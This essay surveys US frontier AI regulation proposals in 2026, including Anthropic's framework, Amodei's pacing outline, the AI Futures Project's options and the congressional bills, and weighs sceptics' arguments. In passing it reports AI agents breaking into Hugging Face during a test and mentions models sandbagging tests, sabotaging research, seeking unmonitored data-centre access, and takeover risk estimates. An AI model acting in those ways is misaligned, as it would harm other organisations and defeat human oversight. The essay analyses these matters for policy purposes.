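1. The developer tests its models for the four dangers. It publishes the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and reports on its overall risk at least every six months.
2. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted reports, gets access to the company's most capable models and publishes a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.
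3. A government agency reads all this and looks for one of four faults. The documents may be missing, the evaluator may be unqualified or have a conflict of interest, the company may have given the evaluator too little time or access, or the company or evaluator may have found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.
4. If the agency finds a fault, it can seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company puts things right or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

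Anthropic presents the last two steps as options for lawmakers. One optional safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any penalty. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second, a government scientist who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing if the company and a properly qualified evaluator both disagreed. A great deal would then depend on who picked the evaluator. Anthropic expects some companies to shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

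The two companies also disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once the federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working standards, it would override laws already in force with nothing ready to replace them. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework, and only for the specific functions that law covered.

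Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture by proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would drop the computing threshold and apply the law based on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. American law already works this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

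They mainly argue that training compute has become a poor proxy for ability. Around the time of the SB 1047 veto in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better when they use more computing power to answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

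The count is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that the company restarted halfway. If a model kept learning after release, there would be no obvious point at which to stop counting. Their hardest case is a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently.

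A law that applies to companies could also regulate practices that are not properties of any model, such as how a developer guards its research secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. The July break-in, for example, began with how OpenAI had set up a test, and such a law could cover that setup whether or not OpenAI meant to sell the model.

A company-based trigger would miss a small company that copies a large one's model cheaply or finds a much more efficient way to build its own. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, applies at least as strongly to a spending threshold. The trigger also determines only whom the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could be combined with light or strict duties.

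### Amodei's November outline

In June, Amodei wrote that stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material. Less than six months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed several. Most of the five elements in his outline concern what happens inside a company before it releases anything.

Under the first, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, passing the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. The second would require testing by government agencies or private testers they license. Government could then block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye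 oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process".

Blocking a training run is harder than blocking a release, because there is no finished model to test. Officials would have to judge from the company's plans, the abilities of earlier models and any tests they could run on partly trained versions. The outline sets no threshold for unacceptable risk, so officials would also have to set one through the administrative process.

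The third element is the embedded evaluator, which Amodei first proposed in September and modeled on bank supervision. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story, reports an objection from Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. Bank examiners belong to an agency that can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in the worst case, close. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. If the company also chose them and could ignore what they found, Hill said, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

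The November outline would give the government power to act on what evaluators discovered, which partly answers Hill. Two of Hill's other points still stand. Bank examiners have failed to prevent some large collapses, and after crises people often accuse them of getting too close to the banks. Albert Ziegler, who leads a team that tests unreleased models at the security company XBOW, said in the same story that some serious risks may appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never try.

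The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of competitive pressure on the company. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days, according to Parekh.

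A wait of this length may not slow AI progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model for forecasting how fast AI would improve once it was doing AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (the "ASI" of their title) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the company has to wait again with each new generation. On these figures, the waiting period alone would provide about four months of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

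The rest would have to come from the fifth and vaguest element, a legal limit on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes it as a set of capability thresholds that a company could not pass, in training or in use, unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would make companies' voluntary if-then commitments legally binding.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants ordinary liability to continue, so that a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it followed every federal rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but calls what Anthropic counts as good practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a law that held every company to that standard would still leave too much risk.

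### Four ways to slow development

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, had set out four options for how pacing rules could work in practice in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group put the options together in about a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move towards better but more difficult ones, choosing either the second or the third. All four depend mainly on outside auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

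The first option is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any other computers idle. The companies would keep their income but could not train anything. The group admits that companies could generate data before the stop to train on afterwards, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A strict version would also halt any safety research that needs a lot of computing power. The group regards this option as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

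Under the second option, companies could resume training with a small part of their computing power. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check that the customers were real and that companies were not using them to get around the rule, for example by having another firm generate training data and then buying it back.

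Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable and a regulator could rarely tell it apart from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its products would fund the work alone, and its competitors could use the results. The group would start at 5%, small enough that little would go wrong if companies misused all of it.

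Companies won't want to use their best models and methods in experiments they must publish, so the research may be less relevant to the systems that matter. The group's estimates assume that the published work would also advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would. If a company doubles its computing power, its 5% doubles too. The group therefore wants government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the percentages, but it recognises that companies might train their models to do badly on the tests.

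The deeper weakness is that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer that time later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

The third option does somewhat better on this. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, which is essentially Amodei's waiting period made at least three times longer. That would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get new models before the companies' own researchers did. The rule has the most effect if AI would otherwise improve itself very quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object to the rule.

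Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this, but every exception, such as one for safety work, would give companies something to exploit. The group also expects the rule to slow progress less usefully than its fourth option would if run well.

### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option regulates the danger directly. Several independent assessors, with the same kind of access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and require the result to stay below a limit. A company near the limit could slow down, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, or switch to a safer but less efficient way of building AI. If it could show that an advance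 was safe, it could go ahead.

The AI Futures Project illustrates this with an example in which AI, at full speed, takes 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. In this example, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling could lower this to around 40% while keeping America ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, a 40% risk works out to an average of roughly 1% a month for each.

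It doesn't say how many months the 1% covers. A footnote to that figure instead discusses how to define takeover. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, might come after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's own data centre, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on.

The 1.5 years at full speed does roughly fit. Let *r* be the monthly risk for each company, *n* the number of companies and *t* the number of months. If each company's risk in each month is independent of the others, the chance of at least one takeover is

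1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿᵗ.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 0.42, or 42%.

But the rule is meant to extend those 18 months. If it added a year, the total risk over 90 company-months, at 1% each, would be about 60%. Five companies over the original 18 months would give the same result. To keep the total at 40% in either case, the monthly limit would have to fall to a little under 0.6%. A regulator would therefore have to lower the limit whenever the slowdown lengthened or another company reached the frontier. The formula also overstates the total if the companies share weaknesses, because their failures would then tend to happen together.

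The group itself calls the 1% limit enormously high. It compares the limit with the FAA's for a catastrophic aircraft failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly one in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the FAA's figure. Part of that gap comes from comparing one company with one aircraft. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at once, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would fail in a given hour would be about one in 100,000, not far from the figure for a single AI company. The larger difference is that an aircraft failure kills at most a few hundred people, whereas the AI failure would permanently disempower humanity and possibly cause its extinction.

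Even so, the group thinks getting down to 1% could be extremely hard. A company might need advance plans for a training run that produced a much more capable model than expected, or for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to its data centre. The assessors would also have to believe that the company would follow those plans.

This option's greatest weakness is that nobody has shown they can make such estimates. METR, one of the groups that investigated the July break-in, already publishes assessments of AI companies' risks, but its risk report contains no numerical estimates of the kind the rule would need. Companies would press the assessors for low figures. A hostile government could use a subjective score to punish a company it disliked, which would be much harder with a rule about shares of computing power. The option also rewards companies for keeping risk low over the next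 few months and may do little for research that takes years. If lawmakers adopted it and ran it badly, it could displace cruder rules that are harder to cheat.

For now, a rule that inspectors can check seems the safer choice, even though it partly measures the wrong thing. Auditors could learn fairly soon to measure computing power or check a model's age. A limit of 1% means little until different assessors reach similar numbers for the same company.

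### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three therefore go further than OpenAI's blueprint.

| Bill | Sponsors | Before release | Who evaluates |
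|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | No licence and no binding federal safety standards, but government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | The developer needs approval for each advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |

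The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when officials are slow. An overworked regulator holds up the release if the developer needs approval, as under MONITOR, but may let a dangerous model through if government only has the power to block. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company can go ahead if officials are late.

SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills that would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally and that deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would give legal force to something like Amodei's fourth and fifth elements, although the bill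 leaves the actual limits to be set later.

SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Amodei would hold a company liable when it has failed to take reasonable care. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill may go further, because victims might not have to prove carelessness. This difference could decide a lawsuit over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which knew little about how OpenAI had run its test.

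None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

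Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE AI the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its main defect is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI developed at full speed would go from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts in the same 18 months.

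Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a bill more likely to pass but not necessarily to become law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may be willing to cooperate on AI safety.

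## The case that regulation does more harm than good

Opponents of bills like these disagree about how dangerous AI is. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies need nobody's approval to build and release a system. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) summarises this view as one in which government would only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, think it carries real risks of misuse that ordinary policy can handle. Other opponents accept that AI might kill everyone, but expect governments to make that more likely.

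Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore counts against some sceptics of regulation much more than others. Winter and Bullock suspect that most enthusiasts for permissionless innovation doubt, without saying so, that AI will become very powerful. The incidents of 2026 make that doubt harder to sustain, but they have little bearing on the argument that governments are incompetent.

### Rules that miss their target

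Lawmakers can rarely regulate a danger directly, so they regulate something easier to recognise. A town that wants a safe, quiet park bans "vehicles", and later has to decide whether the ban covers electric wheelchairs and drones. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when the word or measure it relies on fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule can cover too little or too much.

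The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered too little. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years about whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress allowed home copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become standard in homes and wrote a long, detailed statute around them. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer hard drive.

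The tape recorders never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not apply, because the Rio copied its music from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that any manufacturer could now escape the act by passing music through a computer. The law was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it passed the first law on driverless cars in the United States. The law's definition was so broad that it also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

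Limits on exporting supercomputers went wrong more gradually. In 1991 the US government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the figure six times, and by the end of 2000 it was about 436 times the original. By then buyers could link cheap computers together and outperform most supercomputers, so the limit no longer had much bearing on the danger. Officials kept using the measure until 2006.

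California's SB 1047 would probably have been another example. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A state agency could later change the operations threshold but not the cost threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written while the legislature was considering the bill in 2024, Mowshowitz objected to requiring both, because as computing got cheaper, developers could do more and more training for less than $100 million and remain outside the law.

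Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the price halved every two years, the same money would buy 2.9 × 10²⁶ after two years and 5.7 × 10²⁶ after four.

Better training methods undermined the $100 million figure even faster. In December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that roughly matched leading American ones on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run took around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold. The drafters had treated a cost of $100 million as a sign that a model was among the most capable, but within months of the veto it was a poor guide to capability.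 Nobody has shown that V3 could contribute to a catastrophe, so a law that didn't cover it would not necessarily have overlooked a danger.

The 1992 home-taping act and SB 1047's $100 million threshold both covered too little. That mistake makes a rule useless and may create the false sense of security Newsom warned of, but it doesn't hold back the technology. Portable music players, for example, did very well under the home-taping act. To show that regulation does harm, sceptics need cases like the Nevada law or the limits on supercomputer exports, which cost American manufacturers sales while foreign customers could increasingly buy similar machines elsewhere.

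Experience with AI laws has strengthened the sceptics' premise that lawmakers cannot foresee how the technology will develop. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written in July 2025, describes how the drafters of the EU's AI Act first aimed at particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, and then had to adjust again when developers began improving models by letting them think for longer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face could still go unreported unless regulators interpret the act in light of its purpose. SB 53 may also fail to cover that attack, the best-known AI incident of the year.

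Even Amodei has warned that fast progress makes it "very easy to set rules about the wrong things", a remark Frazier (2026) quotes with approval in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*.

The best reply is that lawmakers can plan for being wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can interpret the details in light of that purpose, and letting an agency update the details quickly. In October 2022, for example, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the limits. A year later the department extended the limits to the new chips. The change took effect within a week of the announcement, but Nvidia had already had most of a year to sell them.

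The Institute for Law & AI has told California that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". But California cut a provision from SB 53 that let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, leaving only yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

Frequent updating may not be enough if the measures keep failing. Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that any measure degrades once companies compete to do well on it. Replacing each degraded test with a better one treats every failure as a local technical problem and leaves in place the competitive pressure that caused it.

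Leicht does, though, support reporting requirements, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, because they make sense whatever form AI takes. He thinks nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive rules, but he also opposed the federal attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The historical cases support roughly this position. They show how rules go wrong, but because they are all failures, they can't show how often rules for new technology fail.

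### The cost of delay

A rule that works as intended can still do more harm than it prevents. In a 2025 essay, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the losses from strangling AI "incalculable" and says delay itself does harm by holding back self-driving cars, medical tools and defences against hackers. Victims of delay are also harder to identify than victims of accidents, so officials have more reason to fear blame for approving something dangerous than for holding back something useful.

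Nuclear power is the standard example. Sceptics argue that regulators made reactors so expensive that power companies burned coal and gas instead, and the air pollution killed people. Winter and Bullock, who favour preparing to regulate AI, accept much of this. They think lifting the barriers to nuclear power could have prevented pollution that has probably cut short hundreds of thousands of lives. The estimate depends on how much of the cost of reactors came from regulation instead of, say, badly managed construction, and on what fuel the reactors that were never built would have replaced. Nobody can observe either one. But even a much smaller toll could exceed the harm that the strictest rules prevented.

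The comparison with nuclear power fails when it comes to weapons. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anybody would let private citizens buy nuclear bombs, however badly governments have regulated power stations. Governments can usually treat reactors and bombs separately. It is much harder to separate the safe and dangerous uses of a frontier model, because the same ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. If AI has military uses as significant as those of nuclear fission, governments will almost certainly regulate it in some way, and the remaining question is what kind of regulation to adopt.

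Aviation is a better precedent for the regulation camp. A Lawfare article from the time of Biden's executive order notes that the FAA approves new aircraft before they fly, and that other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. Flying became common despite these rules. A sceptic can answer that aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, while frontier AI has no comparable record.

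The length of the delay matters too. Nuclear construction in the United States stalled for decades, whereas in Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait between generations of AI postponed superintelligence by 126 days. Cato cites forecasts that AI will add between 1% and 15% to US output over the next decade. If a rule pushed the whole gain back by 126 days, the country would take a large one-time loss of roughly a third of one year's gain, or between 0.3% and 5% of a year's output.

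A similar calculation can be done for lives. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. To make up for those deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of everyone dying by at least 0.75 percentage points. A 126-day delay would have to lower it by about 0.26 points.

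If the danger is close to Christiano's 10% and a delay would cut it by a tenth, even a year's delay is worthwhile. By the same calculation, someone who puts the danger at 0.5% could not justify a year's delay, however well regulators used the time. If future generations count too, even a tiny reduction in the danger would justify a delay. The argument from delay is therefore strongest for people who think a catastrophe very unlikely, or who doubt that waiting would make it less likely.

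Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy, according to *At a glance*, their guide to their essays. If they are right, nobody can use Christiano's figure to justify a delay or 0.5% to rule one out.

### Regulatory capture

Sceptics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. They point to regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Large companies can lobby for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

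David Sacks has pressed this charge hardest. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Two days later, he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

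Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, as Irving's proposal for a one-company pause shows, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A rule could still be good even if Amodei wants it for selfish reasons.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf raises nearly the opposite worry. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei wants the industry to police itself under rules that happen to favour Anthropic. He argues, for example, that the embedded evaluators would depend on the companies they were checking if the industry paid them what AI engineers earn, and would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much. Karpf compares this to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which was supposed to be an independent check on the energy company before it collapsed in 2001.

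Karpf concludes that government should regulate more aggressively and make companies pay for the harm they cause, which is far from what Sacks wants. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is also suspicious of the chief executives. He complains that they talk like passive witnesses to a danger somebody else should prevent.

Amodei's November outline, published after Karpf's essay, partly answers him. It would let government block a training run, and it suggests a wait between generations at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. A company trying only to impose its existing practices on others would have no reason to ask for that. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That is mild evidence against a scheme to protect all the large companies, since the others should have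 been keener, but it isn't evidence against Karpf's narrower charge that the rules would help Anthropic against its rivals.

If large companies were capturing regulation to keep out small ones, we would also expect bills to become more burdensome for newcomers as they moved through a legislature. SB 53 became less burdensome for them. The California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that drafters added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and its September 2025 analysis says they later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns. Frazier reports that start-ups still dispute that such exemptions free them from extra compliance costs, and thinks lawmakers should look at what the companies actually experience.

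The better-documented form of industry influence is weakening the rules. According to Constantin, Hendrycks told the DealBook panel that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that companies blocked them for years. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns of a subtler version, in which risk management turns into technical procedures that suit large companies' ways of working but do too little to reduce harm. An inspector could test for this by checking whether the required paperwork ever leads a company to change a model or delay a release. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it has kept new companies out.

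### Trusting government with the power

Some sceptics accept most of what the regulation camp says about the danger but still don't want governments to control AI. They argue that governments have little incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of its victims would be foreigners or people not yet born, who won't vote in the next election. Building military power and favouring well-organised industries bring quicker rewards. A government that controlled AI might therefore hold back peaceful uses while racing to develop weapons, much as several governments did with nuclear technology.

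This is a strong argument against letting government take over AI development. It is weaker against inspections and safety tests, because governments can build military AI whether or not they regulate companies.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn imagines how ordinary bureaucracy could make a catastrophe more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four short stories:

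- A safety team wants to investigate worrying abilities in a new model, but must spend its time fixing a small defect in face recognition because an outdated rule requires it.
- A regulator refuses a small lab the computing power for a harmless safety experiment, while defence contractors get theirs by filling in a simple form.
- A frightened country shuts down its AI companies, and the research moves to places that care less about safety.
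- A licensing law ends the open release of useful models, leaving everyone dependent on a few giant companies.

1a3orn intends the stories as patterns. Some contradict each other, but 1a3orn strongly expects more than one to occur under heavy regulation.

Amodei, who is in the regulation camp, has supplied evidence for the first story with what he learned about rigid lists of requirements from Anthropic's own safety policy. The second resembles the trouble the AI Futures Project expects regulators to have telling safety research from other research. The fourth has not happened. The American state laws in force or awaiting their start dates do not require a licence to release a model, openly or otherwise, though the MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models.

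Opponents of regulation fear deliberate abuse as well as bureaucratic error. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026) introduces an interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger by warning that controls on AI would give governments "extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise". Hodak's remark about a surveillance state expresses the same fear about a ban on training.

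Governments have overreached with software before. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption programs, proposed that it should always have a way to read encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such a program. Court rulings and policy changes eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They also worry about a current example of government control, the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

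That designation followed a dispute over the limits Anthropic had placed on government use of its models. One of the main disagreements was over surveillance of Americans. In an interview with Mounk, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, explains that the government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone but can often acquire data about people in other ways. AI makes such data much more useful because it can read far more than human analysts could. An official with the power to block a company's models could use it to punish the company for refusing this kind of work.

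The events of 2026 support this worry but also complicate it. The government acted against Anthropic without any frontier AI statute, and it used export controls to force models out of use in June. Officials can still act when AI is unregulated, and the older powers they use may have fewer safeguards than a new law could provide. Congress could require an agency to publish its reasons for blocking a model and, as one option in Anthropic's framework would, to persuade a court first.

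Congress could also restrict what government does with AI. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse to carry out abusive orders, but a government could build AI systems that always obey. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress to approve the riskiest government uses in advance. A new regulator would make that kind of check more important, because the same government would be both judging AI companies and buying from them.

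### Rules that outlive their reasons

Most of these dangers would be temporary if lawmakers could easily withdraw a bad rule, but Winter and Bullock think regulatory regimes are much harder to change than people expect. Companies hire staff and design products around a rule, officials build careers on enforcing it, and its original supporters see repeal as a defeat. The supercomputer limits kept using the same measure for nearly seven years after clusters of ordinary computers had made it meaningless. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1984, still bans "unauthorized access" in terms so loose that, read literally, they would criminalize anyone who checked social media at work against company policy. The courts eventually narrowed the ban, but only after prosecutors had charged people for that kind of conduct.

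Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government that gains emergency powers over AI may claim similar powers over later digital technologies, since AI will not be the last one with dangerous uses. They ask advocates of strict controls to say now how far they would go, for example whether they would restrict openly released models or the movement of researchers between countries.

But many rules are repealed, replaced or postponed. Nevada quickly replaced its driverless-car law, and the encryption controls ended. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses. Executive orders are especially easy to undo. Repealing a statute usually takes a new majority, which is a reason to draft statutes more carefully.

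Frazier suggests adding sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, and requiring data collection on whether the law works. Sunset clauses counter inertia because the law would end if legislators did nothing. But they would also give companies a reason to wait out a burdensome law, and a legislature could let a useful one lapse through neglect. Reviews without an expiry date are weaker. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that American agencies often treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

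Opposing every rule has risks for sceptics too. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). After seeing companies block narrow rules, Hendrycks now wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. A legislature that acts in a hurry after a disaster is likely to write the kind of broad, lasting law that sceptics fear most.

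### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to controlling frontier models. In their April 2025 essay, they call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and say that this does not require drastic policy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal", which people often misunderstand, does not mean mundane or predictable. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they object only to aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047, not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

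Their view has an economic half and a safety half, and people who accept one often reject the other. The economic half is that AI will change work slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise and comply with existing regulations before a new ability makes much difference. The journalist Derek Thompson finds this persuasive but thinks the safety half may be wrong. He argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its makers did not expect, which could justify "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies release.

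In their reply of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who don't need to reorganise anything. For misuse, they rely instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences at least as well as attackers can use AI. They consider an intervention extraordinary if it acts on expected harm before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they say it needs.

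A pause ordered by a president under emergency powers would have all three features. A licence created by Congress would lack the third, and a duty to report incidents after they happen would have none. Whether the second is present depends on the kind of danger. If a criminal misuses a model, restrictions on its developer fall on someone other than the wrongdoer. But if a company's own agents break into another company during a test, as in the July attack, the developer is directly responsible, and their objection on this point loses its force.

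The main practical objection to regulation is that dangerous AI capabilities will spread despite controls. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and in May Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that openly available models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. To limit access to a dangerous capability, a government would have to license releases, restrict open models and keep tightening the rules as training got cheaper. If the controls then failed, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

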